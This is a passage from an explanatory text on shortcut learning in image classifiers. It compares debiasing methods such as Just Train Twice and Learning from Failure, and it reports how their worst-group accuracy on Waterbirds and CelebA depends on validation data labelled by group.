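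Nam and colleagues proposed Learning from Failure, in which a deliberately biased network identifies examples for a second network to emphasise. Fazla and Hashemi ran the first and last two methods themselves and took the other figures from earlier papers, which may have used different networks and settings. The gap between the last two rows is smaller than the variation between runs. The table does show that 0.5% counterexamples can be enough for a fairly accurate classifier, at least when the core feature is as easy to learn as a digit. Even a perfect selection of a tenth of the training set would raise *q* only to 5% here, because counterexamples make up only 0.5% of the full set.

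The validation column matters because most of these methods have settings to choose. If *q* is also 0.5% in the validation data, a classifier that gets every counterexample wrong loses only half a percentage point of average accuracy. Choosing the settings by average accuracy can then favour a classifier that relies on the shortcut. If the validation data contain no counterexamples, a classifier that uses only the ground can get a perfect score.

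Liu and colleagues compared settings chosen for worst-group accuracy with settings chosen for average accuracy. Puli and colleagues made a similar comparison, but replaced average accuracy with the mean of the accuracies for the two labels, which gives the rarer label more influence.

| Method and study | Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, tuned with group labels | Worst-group accuracy, tuned without them |
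|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| | CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure (Liu and colleagues) | Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| | CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice (Puli and colleagues) | Waterbirds | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| | CelebA | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| Spectral decoupling (Puli and colleagues) | Waterbirds | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| | CelebA | 81.4% | 70.3% |
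| σ-stitch (Puli and colleagues) | Waterbirds | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| | CelebA | 81.1% | 76.7% |

Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure depend heavily on validation data that identify the worst group. When Li, Kumar and Pathak tested methods without these data, Just Train Twice scored 32.9% on Waterbirds, barely above standard training, and 42.1% on CelebA, below standard training. Margin control lost much less without these data, although with spectral decoupling it still lost 11 points on CelebA.

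The validation set can be small. Liu and colleagues reduced the one for Waterbirds to 119 pictures with group labels, and Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%. With half as many pictures, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 pictures were enough. But even a small labelled set requires someone to know what the shortcut is, and nobody knew about the feeders and water jets in ImageNet until Neuhaus and colleagues looked for them.
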